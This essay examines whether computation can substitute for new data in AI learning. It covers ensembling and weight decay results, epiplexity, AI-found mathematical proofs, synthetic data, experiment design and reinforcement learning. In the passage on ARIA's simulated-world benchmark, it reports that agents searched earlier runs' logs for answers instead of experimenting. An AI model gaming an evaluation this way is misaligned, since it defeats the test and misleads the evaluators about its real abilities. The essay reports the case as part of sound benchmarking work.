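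Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for methods that would make extra computing power useful. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but allowed any number of passes over it. With standard methods, repeated passes helped at first, but after too many the models began to overfit, meaning they memorized details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with standard methods was 3.75.

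They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and so discourages memorizing. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. As the models grew, loss now kept falling toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Next, they trained several models from different random starts and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model may learn different patterns from the same text, so together they can use more of it. This lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

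With standard methods, reaching 3.17 would take 5.17 times as much text. That figure depends on extending fitted curves to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and did as well as standard methods would with 3.75 times as much text. Running so many large models takes a lot of computation, but a single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

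Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger reduction in the data needed. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with unlimited time and computing power, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. By March 2026, an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The rule that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter, would pair 100 million tokens with a model of 5 million parameters, so the ensemble was 3,600 times the usual size.

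Savings like these depend heavily on what researchers compare them with, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, learn more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues reproduced this on 100 million tokens, with losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor settings in the ordinary model. Hiding random words still helped ordinary models with strong weight decay, but only as much as 1.3 times the data would.

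| Experiment | Data budget | Equivalent increase in data | Does the gain level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times as trained, 2.3 in the limit | Yes, at a loss of about 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times as trained, 5.17 in the limit | Yes, at a loss of about 3.17 |
| Ensembles on mathematical text (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 times | Almost flat between four models and eight |
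| Large ensemble (Q Labs) | 100 million tokens | 10 times | Unclear from a single comparison |
| Hidden words added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3 times | Unclear, but similar for the two largest models |

The experiment on mathematical text started from a model already trained on a large amount of other text. An ensemble of eight versions, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single version trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Some of this reduction in data came from better training settings, which alone raised a single version's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Going from one version to two then added 3.0 percentage points, going from two to four added 1.6, and going from four to eight added 0.2.

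### Does mathematics limit how fast anything can learn?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (OMN, 2023) argues that intelligence is probably limited by the information available to it. OMN, a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, thinks a system must build its inferences one after another, and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else. On this view, a mind can't be superintelligent and know nothing about the world. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay, argues from scaling laws that data set a fundamental limit on any intelligence. It asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

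Learning has limits, such as the one bit that a yes-or-no observation can provide at most, but today's models are too far from such limits for them to explain why training takes so much text. Kim and colleagues got the benefit of several times as much data from the same 200 million tokens by changing only the training method, so the standard method must have been leaving a lot of information unused. The way children learn suggests that models could get still more from the same data, although children's other senses and what they inherit make the comparison uncertain.

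OMN's point about sequence implies a limit on how many steps a system can skip, but not on how quickly it can take them. The exception for reused knowledge is also a large one for a model that has read trillions of words, because it has so much knowledge to reuse.

The argument from scaling laws has better support. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the loss fell at almost the same rate with their methods as with standard ones. If that pattern continues, better training reduces the data needed by a constant factor, but each further improvement still requires just as large a proportional increase in text. However, Frank's results suggest that young children don't follow the same pattern.

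### Does more thinking about fixed data soon stop paying?

The returns from any one method in these experiments fall quickly. According to the formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to single models with strong weight decay, doubling the parameters from 300 million to 600 million lowers the loss by 0.09, the next doubling lowers it by 0.04, and the one after that by 0.02.

Even unlimited computing power could substitute for only a limited amount of extra text. It would lower the loss from 3.75 to 3.17, just under a third of the way to the 1.9 or so that Kim and colleagues estimate for unlimited text. Four to eight times as much text would lower the loss by the same amount.

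But better methods have repeatedly lowered the limit. With 200 million tokens, the standard methods could not get the loss below 3.75, but stronger weight decay and ensembles did. Nobody knows how much further an untried method could lower it. The experiments therefore suggest that more of the same processing brings diminishing returns, but they don't show that people have found the best kind of processing.

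They also used thousands of times less text than the largest training runs. For those larger runs, Villalobos and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula that enlarging models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could help about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power, after which the gains would level off. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fits poorly when models reread their data, because extra parameters help less when text is scarce. Enlarging models might therefore stop helping sooner than Villalobos and colleagues calculated, though ensembles could make up some of the difference.

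Nearly all the extra computing power in these experiments went into learning to predict the same text better. A person who has read a theorem can also spend time working out what follows from it, and the returns to that kind of thinking may be quite different.

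## Knowledge gained by computation without new data

The rules of Go fit on a page. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with the rules of Go, chess and shogi and learned only by playing against itself. By 2018 it played all three games better than any person.

By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero gained almost no information from training. The rules and the training program determine everything in training except the random numbers, which have nothing to do with Go. Someone with the rules, the program, the random numbers and unlimited time could work out the entire trained network, so they would learn nothing new from seeing it. But the network takes up megabytes and contains a great deal about good play that no person could have learned just by reading the rules.

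The puzzle comes from assuming unlimited time to compute. Shannon's entropy measures the uncertainty of an observer who has worked out every consequence of what they know. That observer would know the best move in every Go position from the rules alone. Real players are uncertain because they can't do the whole calculation, and doing more of it makes them less uncertain.

### A measure for limited observers

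Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes limited computing power into account. They begin with three ideas from classical information theory that seem to conflict with experience:

1. Deterministic processing can't add information. But AlphaZero learned from games it generated itself, and language models can learn from text that other models write.
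2. The order of the data doesn't affect how much information they contain. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, and multiplying two large primes is far easier than recovering them from their product.
3. A model can at best reproduce the process that generated its data. But predicting sometimes takes more skill than generating. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant clues, while a reader has to work out the name from the clues.

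To resolve these conflicts, Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into structure and apparent randomness. Suppose an observer can only run programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible data X. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is its loss, added up over the whole dataset. The two parts are then

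epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X))

Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. For example, suppose a 50-bit program treats a 1,000-bit file as random, for a total of 1,050 bits. A slower 200-bit program uses patterns in the file to record it in only 300 more bits, for a total of 500. For an observer with time to run the slower program, the file has an epiplexity of 200 bits and an entropy of 300. For an observer without the time, the figures are 50 and 1,000.

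Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods takes the model's loss on each token when the token first appears in training, subtracts the final model's loss on the same token, and adds up the differences. The sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. This area is small for a repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once, and zero for random digits, because the loss never falls. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. The other method, which trains one network on data generated by another, is more rigorous but 2 to 10 times slower, and its estimates are usually several times smaller.

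Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for the area from scaling laws. When model size is unlimited, the area is B × β/(1 − β) × D^(1−β), in the notation of the Chinchilla formula. With the 2022 constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 13 gigabytes of structure and about 340 gigabytes that still look random. Images have even less structure for their size. In one set of small images, more than 99% of the information looked random, mainly because exact pixels are hard to predict.

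### Experiments with automata and chess

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules, so it takes 8 bits to specify one. Finzi and colleagues showed language models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. The first row completely determines the later one, so an observer with unlimited time who knew the rule would have no uncertainty. The models' results depended heavily on the rule:

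| Rule | Behavior | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Never improves | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex patterns that move and collide | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules take equally long to describe and to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Computation can therefore produce learnable structure, trivial patterns or apparent noise.

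Another experiment used records of chess games. One group of models read each game's moves and then its final position, which follows easily from the moves. The other group read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues then trained both groups further on two new tasks. Both groups did equally well at chess puzzles, but the models that had read the position first were considerably more accurate at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that the harder order taught them more about chess. But the judging task also starts from a written position, so those models may have benefited from practice at reading one.

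More computing power can also make structure unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues let some models write out the intermediate rows for rule 54. Above a certain amount of computation, these models suddenly did better than the others, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the short rule step by step, so they no longer needed to know how the patterns move and collide. Similarly, a player who could search every continuation of a Go game would not need strategy.

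### Data that only look random

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a 128-bit seed produces a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The Shannon entropy of the gigabyte is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. After seeing a little more than 128 bits of the output, an observer with unlimited time could try every seed and almost certainly predict everything that follows.

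Finzi and colleagues prove that almost all of the string looks random to any observer whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the string's length, and that its epiplexity is close to constant. An observer with unlimited computation could predict the string with nearly perfect accuracy, but no feasible amount of computation raises accuracy noticeably above 50%. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

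A little data can save a huge amount of computing here. Trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years, while someone who is told the seed can predict the string immediately.

Finzi and colleagues studied a milder version of the problem by hiding some cells of a 32-cell row and training models to predict the row four steps later under rule 30. The models seemed to work through every possible combination of values for the hidden cells and eliminate those that didn't fit as the answer appeared. With h hidden cells there are 2^h combinations, and the computing needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with h, so additional computing had sharply diminishing returns in this task.

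### Does more structure make data more useful?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that models trained on data with high epiplexity will tend to do better at unfamiliar tasks, because they can reuse more of what they learned. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, call this hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026).

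The researchers trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and computer code. The correlation between a text's estimated epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tasks was 0.88, but with only five data points the p-value was 0.05. They also built a method to choose training text for its expected epiplexity. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tests with this method, 42.8% with the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. For models a tenth of that size, the lead over the existing method was only 0.1 percentage points. The evidence so far supports the hypothesis only weakly.

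*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) shows that a higher score for total learned structure doesn't guarantee better performance on a later task. Li made two artificial datasets. The first had highly regular sequences, but only 10% of them contained a useful clue for the later task. The second had less regular sequences, but 95% contained the clue. The first dataset scored higher for total learned structure in all three runs. On the later task, models trained on the second dataset did better by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs, and slightly worse in the third.

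Li's score was essentially the lowest loss a model reached, not the area under the learning curve. A very repetitive dataset does well on Li's score but has low epiplexity, so the experiment doesn't directly refute epiplexity as a measure. But its main point also applies to epiplexity: a dataset may contain plenty of structure irrelevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task.

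*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) raises a milder concern, that epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle and ignores the process of learning it. The estimates do depend on that process, though, and a better training method might find a much shorter program for the same data. Finzi and colleagues can prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for text. The gigabytes of structure therefore describe what today's networks learn, and the true figure could be much lower.

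### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the largest test of how much can be learned without new data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a very short program can list every theorem provable in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The program tries all possible strings and keeps those Lean accepts. To an observer with unlimited time, all this mathematics therefore contains hardly any information, but people have spent centuries working out small parts of it.

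Mathematicians had been trying for about 90 years to find out whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents a proof that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean has verified the proof.

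About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. They had the following input:

- variants of the problem statement, with some groups of agents trying to prove that the fluid stays smooth and others that it doesn't
- a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code
- a proof by other agents that the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, also allow infinite speeds
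- summaries of the most useful ideas from each group, which OpenAI's staff had an AI tool prepare

This included a great deal of earlier mathematics but no new measurements of a fluid. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the outside force might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used that approach to solve a version of the Euler problem in August. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. Such data would have given the agents other people's reasoning but no observations of fluids.

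OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems that includes this one. The rumor was useful because people with limited computing power benefit from knowing which problems are worth attempting, though a perfect reasoner would not have needed it.

The agents solved the famous Navier–Stokes problem within days, writing about 130 billion tokens on it, half as many as in talkie's training text. They wrote another 170 billion on other problems, which produced much less. The only other solution OpenAI announced with this one was for the Euler equations.

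In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how much computing some problems need. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and under the hypothesis, every method needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than that, with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input, though it had learned from earlier research, and the paper cites 92 works.

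OpenAI had published its own refutation a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the algorithm saves no time in practice. Secure pseudorandom generators could also still exist, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still take far too long to solve. But the result does show that experts can be wrong about how much thinking a problem requires, and that a reasoner can find this out without new data.

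More thinking can also produce results after many failures. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member who is not a mathematician had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second attempt, about 60 copies collaborated for a day and a half, checking one another's work and running thousands of numerical tests. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound for the zeros of the function it concerns. The human input in between was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

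These are selected successes, and nobody has published a full count of failed attempts. But OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results that AI has produced in many other fields of mathematics, from sphere packing to group theory. Together, all these results show that human mathematicians could have worked out much more from what they already knew.

### Which rules hold in the world

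The rules of Go hold because people agreed on them, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations only approximate real fluids, because they treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, OpenAI's proof means that the equations must stop describing real fluids under some conditions. This is a conclusion about the world reached by reasoning alone, but it depends on knowing that real speeds are finite. The proof doesn't show what a real fluid would do instead. OpenAI notes that a physicist would have to track the individual particles to find out.

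Calculation can show what a theory predicts, but not whether the theory is true. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict different amounts of bending when starlight passes the Sun. Both calculations are valid, so physicists needed the 1919 measurements to choose between the theories.

Simulations have the same limit. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a risk model can learn a good deal from a simulated market crisis, because it has to find patterns that aren't obvious from the simulator's code. But these patterns follow from the programmer's assumptions. If real investors behave differently, a longer simulation will only teach the model more about the simulated market.

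When the relevant laws are known, computation could in principle replace many experiments. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a short program simulating the basic laws of physics might reproduce much of our natural data, but that no physical observer is likely to have enough computing power to run it. Chemists therefore often measure how a molecule behaves even when its behavior follows from known physics. A system with more computing power might need fewer of these measurements, but it would still need the ones that test the laws.

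### Training models on text that models wrote

AI developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which computers generate. The data processing inequality implies that a model's writing contains no information about the world that was not in its training data or other inputs. The writing can still contain newly calculated results, or present old information in a form that is easier to learn from.

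The case for synthetic data is clearest when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a type of math problem on 20% of attempts. If it tries each problem ten times and the attempts are independent, it will solve 89% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller. A checker such as Lean can pick out the correct solutions, and developers can train the model on them so that it succeeds more often on the first try. The method works because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. No program can check a forecast of a child's grades six years ahead in this way, because the answer doesn't follow from known rules.

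Rewriting text can help a model learn even when it adds no new answers. The chess models learned different amounts from the same games when the researchers changed the order, and rephrasing may similarly bring out connections that the original text leaves implicit. In the 2025 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a small model trained partly on an ensemble's writing kept most of the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble had already done the heavy computation needed to extract patterns from the original text, and its writing let the small model learn them with less.

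Training on unchecked output can also make models worse. Suppose one sentence in a million in the original text mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a new model trained only on them could not learn it. If each new model trains only on a million sentences from the one before, the fact has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this particular loss, but developers can't always tell which web pages a model wrote.

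A model can also seem to improve while becoming less versatile. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models trained on their own output became more likely to answer correctly on the first try, but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The paper argues that training in a closed loop can't add information on its own, and that once a model has learned what it can from its own output, further training only reinforces what it already does.

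AlphaZero avoided this because the rules of Go reliably decide who won each game, and its opponent improved as fast as it did. Language models that set problems for themselves often lack such a reliable check. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured the epiplexity of the problems one system produced over many rounds, and found that it fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily. Su and colleagues got better results by rewarding a generator for producing text that another model could learn from. That model did better on language tests than one trained on text from an unrewarded generator.

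*SCOPE* (2026) keeps the process going by bringing in outside documents. One model reads a document and writes a task about it. A second model, which isn't shown the document, must do the task by searching for the information it needs. The second model can keep improving as long as the documents contain things it doesn't know, so the gains come from both new data and computation.

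## Gaining new information by experiment and trial

A document contains only what somebody has already recorded. An agent that can act can also get information by changing something in the world and seeing what happens. Each result still carries a limited number of bits, but the agent can influence which bits it gets.

### Changing one thing at a time

In London's cholera outbreak of 1849, the physician William Farr found that people on low ground died at much higher rates than people higher up. He blamed foul air, which he thought collected in low places. Djajadikerta points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that low districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames, so polluted water would explain the same records. If height and water quality always go together, collecting more of these records can't show which theory is right.

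The two theories make different predictions when the water changes but the height does not. In 1852 the Lambeth water company moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, while a rival company kept drawing from the dirty stretch. Their pipes ran under the same streets, so neighbors at the same height drank different water. When cholera returned in 1854, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the rival and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

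Suppose the foul-air theory predicts the higher rate for every house in these streets, and the water theory predicts the lower rate for the houses with clean water. If deaths in different houses are independent, finding 4 deaths in 1,000 clean-water houses would multiply the odds in favor of the water theory by about 300 million.

Observers sometimes get lucky, as Snow did when a change he hadn't arranged gave him useful evidence. An experimenter can create the necessary conditions without waiting for them to occur, as Cavendish did when he measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls.

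Experimenters still have to know what to change or measure. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighborhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have come up with the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded one. Researchers needed microscopes and culture dishes to discover it. An experiment also can't separate theories that predict the same result. In 1887 Michelson and Morley found no sign of the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, which would hide its effects. Einstein's theory had no ether, and at first both theories fit the known experiments about equally well.

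### Ten tests or five hundred

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 blood samples and knows that exactly one contains a virus. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. The first test is almost certain to be negative, so it provides only 0.011 bits of information on average. If the laboratory instead tests a mixture of blood from half of the samples, the result eliminates half of them and provides a full bit. Repeating this on the remaining samples identifies the infected one in ten tests.

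The laboratory doesn't have to wait for one result before choosing the next test. It can number the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the ten digits of the infected sample's number, and all ten tests can run on the same morning.

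Good planning therefore saves 98% of the tests here, but no planner can guarantee success with fewer than ten unless it has other information. If the patients' symptoms narrow the search to 16 samples, four tests are enough. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and the laboratory needs about 19 tests on average even with the best possible plan.

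The number of trials that reasoning can save also depends on which tests are possible. Someone with 1,024 keys and one lock has to try the keys one at a time, and thinking about the order helps only if some keys are more likely to fit than others.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning becomes abundant, scientific agents will still have to choose what to investigate by weighing its plausibility, its cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Five independent $10 tests providing 0.2 bits each are much better value than one $1,000 test providing 1 bit. But if each test takes a month and they must run one after another, the $1,000 test may be the better choice.

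### Agents in worlds with unfamiliar laws

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test of how well AI agents experiment when they can't rely on textbook knowledge. ARIA built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, which differ completely from those on Earth. ARIA has not published the details, to keep them out of future training data.

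The system under test, called Albert, is a team of agents that all run on the same language model. One agent explores the world with the three to six instruments available there. A second proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks one to test, and a fourth carries out the experiment. When the records get too long, a fifth condenses them. The cycle repeats until the third agent submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. ARIA tried a series of Gemini and GPT models, ran each one three times per world and counted the rules in its best run:

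| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

Assuming exactly five rules per world, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. These counts are generous, because ARIA kept only the best of three runs and did not penalize wrong rules. Still, they show that models can discover rules that were not in their training data, and ARIA reports that scores rose significantly over the six months before the test.

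In the chemistry world, both models had the same instruments and time limit, so Gemini missed the three rules because of the experiments it chose or how it read the results. It is harder to explain why every model missed certain rules. ARIA describes the worlds as completely observable but gives no human scores to show that a good experimenter could have found those rules.

Another benchmark, *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), tests only whether agents can explain observations they are given. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below the reference explanations on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Agents that explain existing observations this poorly would also fail to use some of the information in new ones.

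In ARIA's second test, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into a material of the highest possible quality, and each experiment lowered Albert's score. Even if each compound could only be present or absent, there would be about a trillion mixtures, far too many to try them all. ARIA let some versions write their own programs and others pass general advice from one run to the next, but neither helped much. Some of the programs were useful, but debugging others took up most of the run.

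In early runs, agents could see logs and working folders from previous attempts, and sometimes looked there for the answer instead of experimenting. ARIA points out that this wasn't irrational, since old logs are useful evidence. Reading another researcher's results is often the easiest way to learn something. But it meant the logs no longer reliably showed whether agents could discover the answer themselves, so ARIA isolated the later runs from one another.

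### How much a reward can teach

Reinforcement learning also gathers information by trial. The model attempts a task, and the reward indicates whether the attempt worked. If the reward is only pass or fail, the information from each attempt is at most the entropy of its result, which is highest when the model succeeds half the time. A model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure, just as the laboratory learned little from its first negative sample.

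| Success rate | Most information per attempt (bits) | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

The figures are the same for a model that fails equally rarely, so a 99% success rate also gives 0.08 bits.

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these rewards with pretraining, in which every token of text provides a signal. Ord estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning wrote 10,000 tokens or more per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long computer tasks may take a million tokens, which reduces the figure to less than a millionth of a bit. At a 1% success rate, even the 10,000-token attempts would provide about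 370,000 times less information per token than pretraining text.

The figure of 3 bits overstates how much a model can learn from a token of text. By the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, Chinchilla's loss was about 2.8 bits per token, and about 2.4 of those bits would remain however much a model was trained. Correcting for this would shrink Ord's ratio roughly tenfold, but the gap would still be very large. Ord also cautions that a reward for partial success can provide more than one bit, that a model may not learn everything its training signal contains, and that much internet text is of little value to anyone.

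Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds from OpenAI's published results that developers typically have to increase reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the improvement that comes from letting a model think 100 times as long. The small amount of information gained per attempt can't fully explain this. If that amount stayed the same, reinforcement learning would need a lot of compute at every scale, but its returns would not diminish faster for that reason. Returns would diminish faster if attempts kept getting longer during training, because each bit would then take more compute than the last.

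### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning gives language models few bits of information, yet it has improved them quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, reports that strong gains often appear within ten training steps. It proposes that these bits are valuable because they all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task.

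A model that could already use 1,024 approaches to a problem would need only 10 bits to identify the best one, if the rewards could divide the options as efficiently as the mixtures did in the sample search. Ten training steps with a few hundred attempts each could provide thousands of bits. Learning a language from rewards would take far more information. Finzi and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens of text contain 13 gigabytes of structure, which is about 100 billion bits, so it would take at least 100 billion pass-or-fail attempts to supply as much.

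The post accepts this limit. It concludes that reinforcement learning works on tasks a pretrained model can almost do already, which is why developers first train models on examples of similar behavior, so that some attempts succeed. It gives the same explanation for why older game-playing programs learned slowly. A program that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play, while a person who already knows how to see and act can pick up a simple game in minutes.

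One of the post's arguments is weaker. It is based on the fact that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is that the attempts succeeded. Contrary to the post, imitation here doesn't provide more information than rewards do.

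### The era of experience

A pass-or-fail reward leaves out most of the information about what happened when an agent acted. A chemist whose reaction fails can also observe the color of the residue and the temperature at which the mixture boiled over. A system that learned from all these observations could get far more than one bit of information from a failed attempt.

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". They wrote that human text can't take AI much further, because good text is running out and contains only what people have already understood. In their view, an agent that keeps acting and learning from the consequences generates its own data, which improve as the agent does, as in self-play. Djajadikerta quotes an earlier essay in which Sutton called for AI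 agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than contain what people have discovered.

The history of cholera supports this point, since no amount of reading about foul air would have revealed the microorganism that causes the disease. Acting also lets a learner look for the information it lacks, as a commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says people do. A model in pretraining cannot choose which text it sees next.

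Djajadikerta doubts that AlphaZero's method will carry over easily to science. The rules of chess determine who won, but scientists have no agreed rule for deciding which of two theories is better. Experiments are also slow, and sometimes their results don't favor either theory.

Learning from experience can take an agent beyond human text, but its instruments and surroundings still limit what it can learn. An agent that only browses the web is still learning from what people wrote, and one that only runs programs will learn a lot about software but nothing new about diseases such as cholera.

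### Waiting for the laboratory

AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because a computer plays them quickly. Physical experiments take as long as their equipment, materials and organisms require.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) adds that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, so the sample may include too many frequent users of AI. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, though many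 seemed worth considering. Some of the backlog may therefore be ideas that a better reasoner would have discarded.

Records of how scientists use AI fit their answers. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks where AI seemed least capable, which included most physical work. In the study's scenarios, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could multiply it by as much as 15 or 16. The study presents these figures as results of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

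If experiments take up a share f of a project's time and no other work can overlap with them, making all the other work instantaneous would speed up the project by a factor of 1/f. For example, a project that spends a quarter of its time on experiments could go at most four times as fast.

This assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, but a better reasoner might need fewer. Halving the number would double the maximum speedup to eightfold. The blood samples show that the savings can be far larger when researchers have been testing possibilities one by one, but that no further savings are possible once every test is well chosen.

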